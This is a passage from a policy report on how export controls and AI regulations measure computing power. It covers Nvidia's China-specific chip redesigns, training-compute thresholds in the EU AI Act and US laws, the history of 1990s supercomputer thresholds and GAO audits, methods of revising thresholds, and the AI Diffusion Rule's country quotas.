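### What the redesigned chips revealed

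The 2022 rule had required a licence only for chips that met both of its thresholds. One was for processing speed, equivalent to 4,800 TPP. The other was for the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives this threshold as 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions together and excluding connections to certain kinds of memory.

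The second condition had a good technical argument behind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) aimed at supercomputers and advanced AI, and both need many chips working together. During training, the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, so a fast chip with slow connections is idle part of the time.

But Nvidia could avoid the rule by changing only the connections. It sold China the A800 and later the H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in AI processing speed but had slower connections. The figures below come from Nvidia's data sheets, except for the densities, which are calculated from die areas of 826 square millimetres for the A100 family and 814 for the others.

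| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Covered in 2022? | Covered in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |

To comply with the rule, the H800 was made with less than half the H100's link speed, but it was still good enough for a leading laboratory. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that sent data between chips while they were calculating. Working around the slower links took engineering effort, and they probably still reduced efficiency somewhat.

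In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, which brought both chips under export controls. It said it wanted to cover chips below the 2022 levels that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", Export Compliance Daily reported.

Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is about 1% below the 2,400 level, and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2, the density at which a chip under that level can still be covered. The density is low partly because the formula divides TPP by die area, and the H20 uses a die as large as the H100's with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Two other Nvidia chips for China, the L20 and L2, came close to different limits, so a manufacturer that knows the exact levels can evidently design to them. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,912 and a density just over 3.1, and the L2 has a TPP of about 1,544.

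The 2023 rule still forced a large cut in the performance it measured. An H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, so a laboratory would need almost seven times as many chips for the same peak training speed. But the rule did not limit memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory, is particularly important for running models. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. To generate a token for one user, the chip must read essentially all the numbers in a conventional model. If a model has 70 billion numbers of one byte each, an H20 can read them all about 57 times a second, and an H100 about 48 times. The H20 is therefore almost a fifth faster at this task, while using less than 3% of its arithmetic capacity.

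The comparison changes when many people use the chip at once, because the chip can read the model from memory once for a whole group of users but must do more arithmetic for each extra user. On the same assumptions, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300. Processing a long question also requires much more arithmetic per reading of the model than producing the answer. However, this calculation ignores the stored data that the chip must also read for each conversation, and that extra reading favours chips with fast memory. TPP is therefore a good measure of capacity for training and a reasonable one for some busy services, but a poor one for models that write long chains of reasoning for relatively few users.

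US policy has moved toward measuring memory bandwidth. In December 2024 BIS placed controls on high-bandwidth memory sold separately, based on its bandwidth per square millimetre. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. The government relaxed this requirement in practice that summer. The January 2026 chip rule combines TPP with memory bandwidth.

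The case for this combination is strong, but chipmakers could design around each added measure. For example, a chip that holds a model in on-die memory would need much less external bandwidth. Each added measure also makes the rule harder to apply, which was the complaint in 2022.

### Installed capacity

All the measures so far apply to individual products. A regulator concerned about clusters can instead measure the total capacity that a customer has or rents. This removes much of the benefit of redesigning chips, because seven slow chips then count roughly the same as one fast chip.

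The 2022 rule included an early version, which required a licence for certain items going to a "supercomputer" in China. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, in a space of no more than 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of 400 equipment racks. About 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit level. The volume limit was meant to ensure that the machines were close enough to work together, but fast optical links now allow machines in different buildings to share a job. An operator could also exceed the volume limit, and so fall outside the definition, by leaving more empty space around its racks.

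President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 based its reporting threshold on connected chips instead of volume. It required reports on clusters in one data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of at least 100 quintillion (10^20) operations per second for training AI. Reaching that capacity would take about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit. The order did not specify which precision to use, so a cluster between those sizes could be above or below the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

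BIS's remote-access rule avoids this ambiguity by adding up TPP, which already includes bit length. Its threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s. Total TPP is probably the best hardware measure for rented computing, because the provider knows which chips it has assigned to the customer and can take their TPP from data sheets.

A customer can still stay under a capacity limit by splitting its orders, including among subsidiaries with different names. Installed capacity also does not show how long the customer uses the machines. A company that rents 2,000 chips for one afternoon has the same peak capacity as one that keeps them for a year, but only the second could train a large model.

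### Cumulative training compute

Training compute includes time. It is the total number of operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate it from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that peak they achieve and the length of the run. It can also work from the design of the model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

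Parameters are the numbers that make up the model. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust them. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, for an estimated total of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act uses this measure to identify models that may pose "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if the model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

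The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the duty to notify can arise before training ends. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as posing systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

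The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, based on criteria such as its size, benchmark results and number of users, and it can change the threshold. The usual threshold in American law is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

| Instrument | Line in FLOP | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, notification and safety duties | Duties in force since August 2025; the Commission's power to fine began in August 2026 |
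| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the Commerce Department | Ended in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 | Licence to export the parameters of unpublished models | BIS never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, with further duties for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
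| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety and incident-reporting duties for large developers | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Of these, only the AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports. The others require a developer to report or take precautions, which is a better use of the measure. An error in a reporting rule creates some paperwork, while an error in an export rule can block a harmless sale or allow a harmful one.

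Errors are likely because training compute is only a rough guide to capability. DeepSeek's V3 was one of the strongest freely downloadable models when it appeared in December 2024, yet it was trained with about a third of the compute that triggers the EU presumption. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute. They can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a finished model work longer on each question, which adds no training compute. A specialised model can be dangerous in one field without being large, so Executive Order 14110 set a threshold for biology a thousand times lower than its general one.

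Training compute is also a hard measure for a cloud provider to apply. The provider can calculate a maximum from the chips and hours a customer has rented, but it cannot tell from this whether the customer trained one model or twenty, or did part of the training elsewhere. Training compute depends on the customer's software, which BIS's 2006 guide had excluded from its rating system. The measure works best when the law applies to the developer, who knows how much compute was used to train each model.

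### Measuring what a model can do

The most direct approach is to test the finished model. To find out whether a model could help an attacker break into networks, evaluators can give it networks to break into. This works for hosted models and could in principle support a rule on exporting the parameters.

Capability tests also have problems. The result depends on the instructions, tools and time that evaluators give the model, so a low score may only show that they did not try hard enough. Developers can train for a known test. A test that is difficult this year may be easy next year, and then it no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. Evaluators also cannot test a model until someone has trained it, so a chip exporter cannot use the result.

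In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a more general measure, perplexity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The idea of using perplexity to define these limits came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

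Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The evaluator shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens:

Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. A model must have learned a great deal about a subject to predict difficult text about it well, so perplexity can serve as a rough guide to general ability.

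The measure is attractive to a regulator because it produces one number, needs no human judge and changes smoothly as models improve. Unlike training compute, it also reflects better methods. But different models divide text into different tokens, so a fair comparison would need results per character or per byte. The test passages would also have to stay secret, because a model that has trained on them will predict them too well.

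Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that laboratories could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. This can make it much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

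Kaplan's last objection is the most serious one to using perplexity as a threshold. A limit on perplexity would leave reinforcement learning as the obvious way to keep improving models, just as the 2022 limit on link speed left Nvidia free to keep processing speed unchanged. A laboratory could even train a model to predict the test text badly while keeping its other abilities. Perplexity may still be useful for comparing models when developers have no reason to manipulate it, but a restriction based on it would give them one.

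### Matching the measure to the risk

The evidence supports using different measures for different legal duties. For chip sales, TPP works best when combined with memory bandwidth. For rented clusters, the sum of TPP across all the chips is better because the choice of chip then matters less. Training compute is suitable for deciding which developers must answer questions, and capability tests are suitable for deciding what should happen to a particular model. The ratings below assume that the company being checked would prefer to avoid the rule.

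| Measure | Risk it suits | Ease of checking | Ease of redesigning around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTP (in MTOPS) | Weapons simulation on single machines of the early 1990s | Low: complex, and sometimes needs confidential data | High: link ordinary machines |
| Adjusted peak performance | Simulation that needs 64-bit precision | High: public data usually suffice | High: use standard networks or shorter numbers |
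| Link speed between chips | Training across many chips | High | High: slow the links and adapt the software, as with the H800 |
| TPP | Training, and services with many users | High: data sheet speed times bit length | Moderate: requires a real cut in speed, but memory can improve |
| Performance density | Combining many small advanced chips | Moderate: needs the die area and manufacturing process | Moderate: use a larger die with parts disabled |
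| Memory bandwidth | Running models, especially for long answers | High | Moderate: keep more data on the die |
| Installed capacity | Large training clusters and large services | Moderate: provider records help, but ownership can be unclear | Low for chip design; high for splitting orders |
| Training compute | New general-purpose models | Low for a cloud provider, moderate for the developer | Moderate: better methods, or training on another model's answers |
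| Capability tests | A specific harm, such as hacking | Low: needs access to the model and skilled evaluators | Moderate: train for the test or hide an ability |
| Perplexity | General ability, before reinforcement learning | Moderate: needs secret text and the model's probabilities | High: improve the model by other means |

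## Setting the number and revising it

A regulator that has chosen a measure still needs a number. A number that is too low covers machines almost anyone can buy, so officials spend their time on licences that protect nothing, while one that is too high lets buyers get the machines the rule is meant to restrict without asking. In 1995 the US Commerce Department paid for a Stanford University study that tried to find a number that would avoid both mistakes. The study was about supercomputers, but its method can be applied to other measured capabilities.

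### The two bounds

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, began with three premises behind computer export controls:

- There are important national security problems that a country cannot solve, or can solve only badly, without powerful computers.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
- Powerful computers have features that allow governments to control them.

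Without such problems and such countries, a control has no purpose. If governments cannot control the computers, it has no effect.

The *lower bound* is the performance of the most powerful computer that a restricted country can get regardless of the rules. That computer may be one the country makes or already has, or an American model sold too widely to track. To judge whether a model can be tracked, Goodman and colleagues considered factors such as its size, how many are sold, how many dealers handle it, and how easily owners can upgrade it. They estimated that a new model becomes too widespread to track within two years. A threshold below the lower bound burdens exporters and achieves little.

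The *upper bound* depends on what the computers are used for. Goodman and colleagues asked engineers and scientists how small a computer they could use for each military task. The answer often depended on how quickly they needed results. Breaking a code may be useful only if it takes less than a day, and aircraft designers work much better with overnight results. Export rules can't prevent tasks that need less computing power than the lower bound. The least demanding of the remaining tasks sets the upper bound, because a higher threshold would allow exports of computers that can do it.

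Designing the F-22 fighter is an example of a task below the lower bound. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, its engineers used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, the unit used at the time. By mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Withholding computers could no longer stop another country from designing such an aircraft, though the country would still need the factories to build it.

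Above the lower bound, weapons research tasks clustered from about 7,000 MTOPS upward. Military operations, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, clustered from about 10,000 upward. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 was therefore defensible. A cautious government would choose a number near 5,000 and control everything it could. A government that wanted to help exporters would choose one just under 7,000, which would still cover every task above the lower bound. Goodman and colleagues also described a compromise, in which a government stops controlling a few tasks because many civilian customers want machines of the same speed.

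The range does not last long. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before 2000. A government can respond by raising the threshold and protecting only the more demanding tasks, but the case for control fails once the lower bound exceeds what even those tasks require. Goodman and colleagues suspected that most military applications were already possible on uncontrollable machines, or would be by the end of the decade, and they recommended a review at least every twelve months. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 follow-up from the same Stanford centre, CISAC, concluded that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

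### How the threshold rose to 190,000 MTOPS

In 1991 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to define one as a machine of 195 MTOPS or more. They raised the threshold to 1,500 starting in early 1994. By then ordinary engineering workstations had exceeded the old one. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to raise the threshold because the company's own products now exceeded it.

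In January 1996, soon after the Stanford study, the government divided the world into four tiers.

| Tier | Main members | Licence requirement in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | None |
| 2 | South America, South Korea, much of South-East Asia, several central European states, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia and other former Soviet states, India, Pakistan, the Middle East | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for everyone else |
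| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Exports essentially prohibited |

The civilian threshold for tier 3 matched the Stanford upper bound, but the military threshold was well below the lower bound. One argument for setting the military threshold that low is that an army may lose time and money if it has to find a machine through other channels. But exporters had to work out which buyers were military, and the distinction was easy to evade. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations after computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

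The government announced five more increases for tier 3 between July 1999 and January 2002, and dropped the separate military threshold in 2000. The table compares the civilian threshold with the performance levels for military applications that McLoughlin and Fergusson list from the two Stanford studies.

| Announced | Tier 3 threshold (MTOPS) | Military applications that newly fell below it |
|---|---|---|
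| January 1996 | 7,000 | Strike aircraft design, some submarine detection, advanced radar imaging (4,000–6,000) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Seabed modelling for submarine design (8,000–9,000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions (15,500–17,500) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Nuclear blast simulation (10,457–21,125), weather forecasting (20,000–22,000), submarine design (from 21,125), automatic target recognition (from 24,000) |
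| January 2001 | 85,000 | Three-dimensional simulation of nuclear weapons (46,000–76,000) |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Processing signals from multi-line towed sonar (from 120,000) |

The threshold grew 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. By the end it exceeded the starting level of every application on the list. The list was a few years old by then, and more demanding applications had probably appeared. Even so, the government was clearly setting the threshold by the speed of the computers on the market rather than the needs of weapons designers.

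### What the auditors found

A 1997 law required the President to justify each increase with a report on foreign supply of the computers, all their significant military uses, and the effect of those uses on American security. Foreign supply helps set the lower bound, and military uses set the upper bound. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, repeatedly found that officials had concentrated on supply and had not studied even that carefully.

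GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) examined the 1996 decision and criticised the Stanford study behind it. Goodman and colleagues had given no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. They assumed that preventing leaks to restricted countries would cost too much, but did not estimate the cost. Some of their criteria were vague, such as the idea that a computer might become hard to track after its maker had sold 200 units, or after several thousand. For lack of data, they had studied only American military applications, not what China or Russia could do with the machines.

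The executive branch had not filled this gap with its own threat assessment, and officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers. The decision still had a large effect, as the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

GAO also described an Energy Department study that shows a weakness in the two-bound method. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and data from the tests might help them make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in their weapons programmes. These machines were below the Stanford lower bound, so the method would have excluded this application. An application can still be dangerous when the computers it needs are too weak to control effectively, and the government then needs other means, such as guarding test data and weapons software.

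The increase to 190,000 MTOPS had the weakest justification. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the President's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies as makers. GAO contacted them and found that only Unisys was producing such a server. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply because, its officials said, industry "had made its case informally". A computer industry coalition co-chaired by Unisys's director of government affairs had requested the higher threshold.

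The President's report contained little about military uses. Defense Department information showed that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the department's computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that the number was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control. Yet the market in the restricted countries was small. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved all but one.

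Commerce replied that its review had been thorough. It admitted that the market might have developed more slowly than expected, but argued that buyers could link cheap computers into clusters and exceed the threshold anyway. The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but disagreed that they invalidated the decision. It argued that weapons designers could do the vast majority of their work on uncontrolled machines, though perhaps slightly more slowly. The Defense Department did not address the findings and said it was already reviewing computer controls.

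GAO answered that clusters were slower and harder to operate. It cited an October 2001 Defense Department study that found clusters did not match single machines from American makers. GAO also said the President's report had not used clustering to justify the increase.

The State Department was probably right about the direction of computing. The American weapons laboratories were moving to clusters, and BIS largely gave up on controlling clusters a few years later. But GAO was right that the government had not made the case. Nobody had established which computers were really beyond control, and depending on the answer, the 98% figure could support either a lower threshold or ending the control altogether.

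### The bounds for AI computing

Chinese companies already have large AI clusters in China. The 2,048 H800 chips behind DeepSeek's V3 model have a combined TPP of about 32 million, well above the 12 million at which BIS's remote-access rule applies. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of smuggled chips reached China through Malaysia.

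The remote-access threshold can still have an effect even though it is below the most powerful system that the restricted country already has. That system is not the right lower bound, because quantity matters more in AI than it did in weapons simulation. A weapons laboratory may need only one suitable machine, but a country's AI companies need many clusters at once to run experiments, train models and serve users, so a cluster in Inner Mongolia does not remove the demand for another in Malaysia.

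A better lower bound for AI is the amount of computing that a restricted customer can get at a reasonable price without a long delay. This is hard to estimate while the number of smuggled chips is uncertain. It surely includes computing from gaming cards, and CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, warned that distinguishing data-centre chips from consumer chips is partly intractable.

A chip threshold can do little about capabilities already available in open models that run on a consumer GPU, so there is a lower bound on the capabilities it can usefully target. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best of these models trail the leading models by a year or less on several benchmarks.

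The upper bound is harder to fix because it depends so much on the harm the threshold is meant to prevent. Suppose a customer has 1,000 H100s and achieves 40% of their peak speed at 16-bit precision, or about 4 × 10^17 operations per second. The customer could train a biological model using 10^23 FLOP, the level at which Executive Order 14110 required reports, in three days. A model like DeepSeek's V3 would take about three months. A model using 10^26 FLOP would take eight years, although a laboratory with 100,000 H100s could train it in a month. Leading laboratories passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so a threshold meant only to keep others from training at that scale could be very high, but one meant to prevent dangerous biological models would have to be so low that it covered many ordinary customers.

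The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites many harms, including high-tech surveillance in its 2023 chip rule, without specifying the minimum amount of computing each requires. The same problem appeared in the 1990s. GAO found in a companion report in 1998 that nuclear weapons were the only use for which the executive branch had identified how particular countries might use powerful computers, and at what performance levels. Under the Stanford method, BIS would defend its threshold with a shorter but more convincing list that leaves out uses needing little computing, probably including much surveillance.

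Even for a single harm, there may be no clear minimum, because more training compute usually makes a model somewhat better at many things without an obvious point at which it becomes dangerous. Hooker (2024) questioned whether any particular amount of compute marks a change in risk, and therefore questioned the value of compute thresholds in general. Heim (2024), partly in work with Leonie Koessler, defended them as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also defended them and proposed a two-stage system, in which compute determines which models evaluators test and the test results determine whether a developer may release them.

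Treating the threshold as a filter answers much of Hooker's objection, because a filter does not need an exact upper bound. It only has to catch most of the dangerous cases without catching too many others. An export threshold can work this way if officials examine each application on its merits, but not if they refuse nearly all of them. Then the threshold determines the outcome, and its errors matter much more.

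Part of this dispute is out of date because Heim wrote in April 2024 and Hooker in July, before models that reason at length before answering became common. Those models made training compute a poorer guide to ability. Installed capacity has an advantage here because it covers the compute for both training and running models.

### How a threshold becomes outdated

A fixed threshold becomes stricter for ordinary customers as they use more computing. Epoch AI reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If growth continues at this rate for two years, total capacity will be almost seven times as large, and a customer whose needs grow as quickly may cross a threshold it was once far below.

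The same threshold also allows more dangerous uses over time, because better methods reduce the computing that each task needs. Goodman and colleagues noticed this effect in the 1990s, when improved software slowly lowered the minimum computing needed for military applications, but it is much faster in AI.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In one extreme case, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents per question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

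Suppose a fixed threshold allows a customer enough computing to answer 1,000 science questions an hour at a certain standard. After two years, each answer costs 13 × 13 = 169 times less. If the whole decline came from using less computing per answer, the customer could then answer 169,000 questions an hour without a licence.

Part of the decline in cost, however, comes from cheaper hardware, which does not help a customer whose hardware is limited. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of AI fell six times faster than the price of compute, which implies that compute became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, or 2.4 times in two years. Dividing 169 by 2.4 leaves a factor of about 70, so the customer could answer about 70,000 questions an hour. The true number is probably lower, because Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new capability until competition removes the premium.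 Their estimate covers only running models, so it does not show how quickly training becomes more efficient.

The decline is fastest for new capabilities, at about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. A regulator that sets a threshold with the newest models in mind should therefore expect to revise it soon.

Other methods give much smaller figures. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of AI services for quality and found that they roughly halved each year, a fall by a factor of about four over two years. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models produce so much more text for each task. Zhu measured prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that reached a given score. The cheapest model matters more for export control, since a restricted customer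 is free to choose it. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed Zhu's result considerably, so a regulator should not base a precise adjustment on any of these numbers.

LawAI, a legal research institute, calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification." *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, its paper on the subject, considers rules that rely on a proxy, such as a technical measure, to achieve some other purpose. Such a rule is misspecified when careless drafting or unforeseen technology stops the proxy from serving that purpose, making the rule ineffective or counterproductive. The 2022 chip rule had a drafting problem, since Nvidia could escape it by slowing the links between chips. MTOPS failed mainly because of new technology, as clusters of cheap machines replaced single supercomputers.

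Changing a threshold's number does not fix a flawed measure. The government changed the MTOPS threshold seven times between 1994 and 2002, but buyers could still link machines that each fell below it. Commerce could not replace the measure because the 1997 law required it to use MTOPS. Legislators can avoid this problem by stating the purpose in the law and letting an agency choose both the measure and the number.

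### Ways to revise a threshold

An agency must first choose the aim of its threshold, because the aim determines whether the threshold should go up or down over time and whether a revision is an improvement. If the aim is to deny an adversary a specific ability, the threshold should fall as methods improve, until it meets the lower bound and the control stops working. If the aim is to stay ahead of the adversary, the threshold can rise with the leading systems, but the agency gives up control of older abilities. The United States raised the MTOPS threshold at every revision, but BIS tightened its chip thresholds in 2023.

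**Scheduled review** is the simplest method, and LawAI called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". But a schedule is easy to ignore. In 1990 the Commerce Department said it would review the definition of a supercomputer every year. The definition changed in 1991 and 1994, the tiers followed in 1996, and the tier 3 threshold then stayed the same for three and a half years. Goodman and colleagues observed that the government tended to put off reviews until industry pressure built up. Congress added to the delay by requiring a six-month wait before each increase, though it later shortened the wait.

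**Delegation to experts** can make revision faster. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* lists a standing technical advisory process and regular updates among possible reforms of US chip controls. It also describes a sliding scale based on performance as an alternative to a single fixed threshold. But the people who know most about next year's machines often work for the companies that sell them, as the Itanium forecast showed. Publishing the evidence helps others find mistakes. GAO could expose the one in 2002 because the President's report had named ten companies, which the auditors could then ask.

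**Expiry dates** force a decision, at least in theory. The law behind the computer controls, the Export Administration Act, lapsed in August 1994, but presidents kept the regulations in effect through executive orders. An expiry date on the threshold alone might work better. After two years, for example, the threshold could rise by a set factor unless the agency published its reasons for keeping it. If the threshold is meant to prevent a very serious harm, it would be safer to keep the old number until the agency acts, though this removes much of the pressure to act.

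**Indexing** changes the number without a new decision. An index based on yearly chip output would set the threshold at a fixed share of the computing power that manufacturers ship. If output grew 2.6-fold a year, in line with recent growth in capacity, a threshold equal to 1,000 H100s would rise to 2,600 after one year and 6,760 after two. This would protect ordinary customers, but it would also multiply the gains from better methods. Combined with the factor of 70 from the earlier calculation, it would let a customer at the threshold do more than 400 times as much of the original task after two years. An index would also need to average several quarters, because output can jump. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter of 2026.

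An index based on the leading systems would set the threshold at a percentage of the largest data centre or training run. This suits a policy of staying ahead, because the permitted gap stays constant. It is unsuitable for preventing a particular harm, since a model that can help someone design a pathogen does not become safer when other companies build better ones. One company could also raise the threshold for everyone by building a larger data centre, although using the average of the ten largest would reduce this effect. Data centres are a more practical basis than training runs, because they are hard to hide and laboratories often keep their training figures secret.

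An index is therefore more useful as the starting point for a yearly review than as a replacement. The agency could calculate the indexed number, publish its estimates of both bounds, and explain why it chose a threshold higher or lower than the indexed number. If it could no longer name a harmful use above the lower bound, it would have to change the measure or end the control.

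## Choosing where the restriction applies

The same threshold can be strict or lenient depending on what the law applies it to. Suppose a company based in Shanghai wants to rent 2,000 H100 chips from an operator in Malaysia. The operator will buy the chips new, and the order comes to about 31.6 million TPP. The table shows how four legal forms would treat this case.

| Legal form | Main example | Who must act | The Shanghai company's order |
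|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on what a country or buyer may import | AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025, since rescinded) | The chip exporter, while BIS keeps the count | Would have used 4% of Malaysia's limit |
| Condition on a sale | January 2026 chip rule | The exporter, with information from the recipient | Outside the rule, because the chips go to Malaysia |
| Direct power over remote access | Remote Access Security Act (a bill) | Whoever provides the access | Would need a licence if BIS wrote a rule covering it |
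| Control by the country of origin | China's draft of October 2026 | The exporter of the Chinese technology | Would need Chinese permission if the company deployed a restricted model there |

BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 uses a fifth form, an end-use control on the chips that the operator buys.

### Quotas by country and buyer

The AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups. Buyers in the United States and 18 allied countries faced few limits, while BIS would have continued to refuse nearly all sales to D:5 countries and Macau. Every other country, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, was limited to a total of 790 million TPP through 2027, or just under 50,000 H100s. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its limit by aligning its efforts on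 export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

A single buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without counting towards its country's limit. Companies that passed a security review had separate, larger allowances. An approved company based in a middle-group country could accumulate the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. An approved American cloud company could place up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

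The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that exporting advanced AI technology anywhere carries some risk of theft or diversion, even to a reliable buyer in an allied country. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where the sale needed no licence. BIS therefore required a licence worldwide, and officials would consider the destination, the amount of computing and the security measures the recipient accepted. BIS also recognised that the benefits of AI would not spread unless foreign buyers could get large numbers of chips. Under its plan, developers would build the largest training clusters in countries with a comparatively low risk of diversion, and other countries would still have enough chips for ordinary use.

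The limit of 50,000 H100s was too high to prevent any particular capability. In one cluster running at 40% of peak speed, that many chips could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in about two months. But BIS expected leading developers to have clusters many times larger than any existing ones by the end of the decade, so the limit would have kept most countries well behind them. The limit was also the same for India and Malta, despite their difference in size.

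The small-order allowance is harder to defend. If thirty buyers in one country each used their full allowance for one year, they could import 807 million TPP, which is more than the national limit for three years. The allowance spares universities and hospitals from applying for a licence, but a smuggler with thirty front companies could also use it.

A quota also counts chips by where they are installed, even if their users are elsewhere. Malaysia's remaining quota would have shrunk by the same amount whether the tenant using the chips was a local bank or a laboratory in Shanghai. The rule needed other provisions to deal with tenants. According to the White House, these were meant to stop countries of concern from training advanced AI systems on chips sold abroad, while still allowing general uses such as banking and telecommunications.

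The rule never took full effect. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that Nvidia opposed it, and partner governments also protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce it. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, quotes BIS as saying the rule hurt relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". That was a fair criticism of the rule's form as well as its numbers, because a quota by country has to rank countries, and governments notice their rank.

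BIS took another 18 months to formally rescind most of the rule. Until then, according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure whether the parts that restated older guidance still applied. The rescission left in place one of the broadest parts, which applies US law to certain advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going.

### Conditions on a sale

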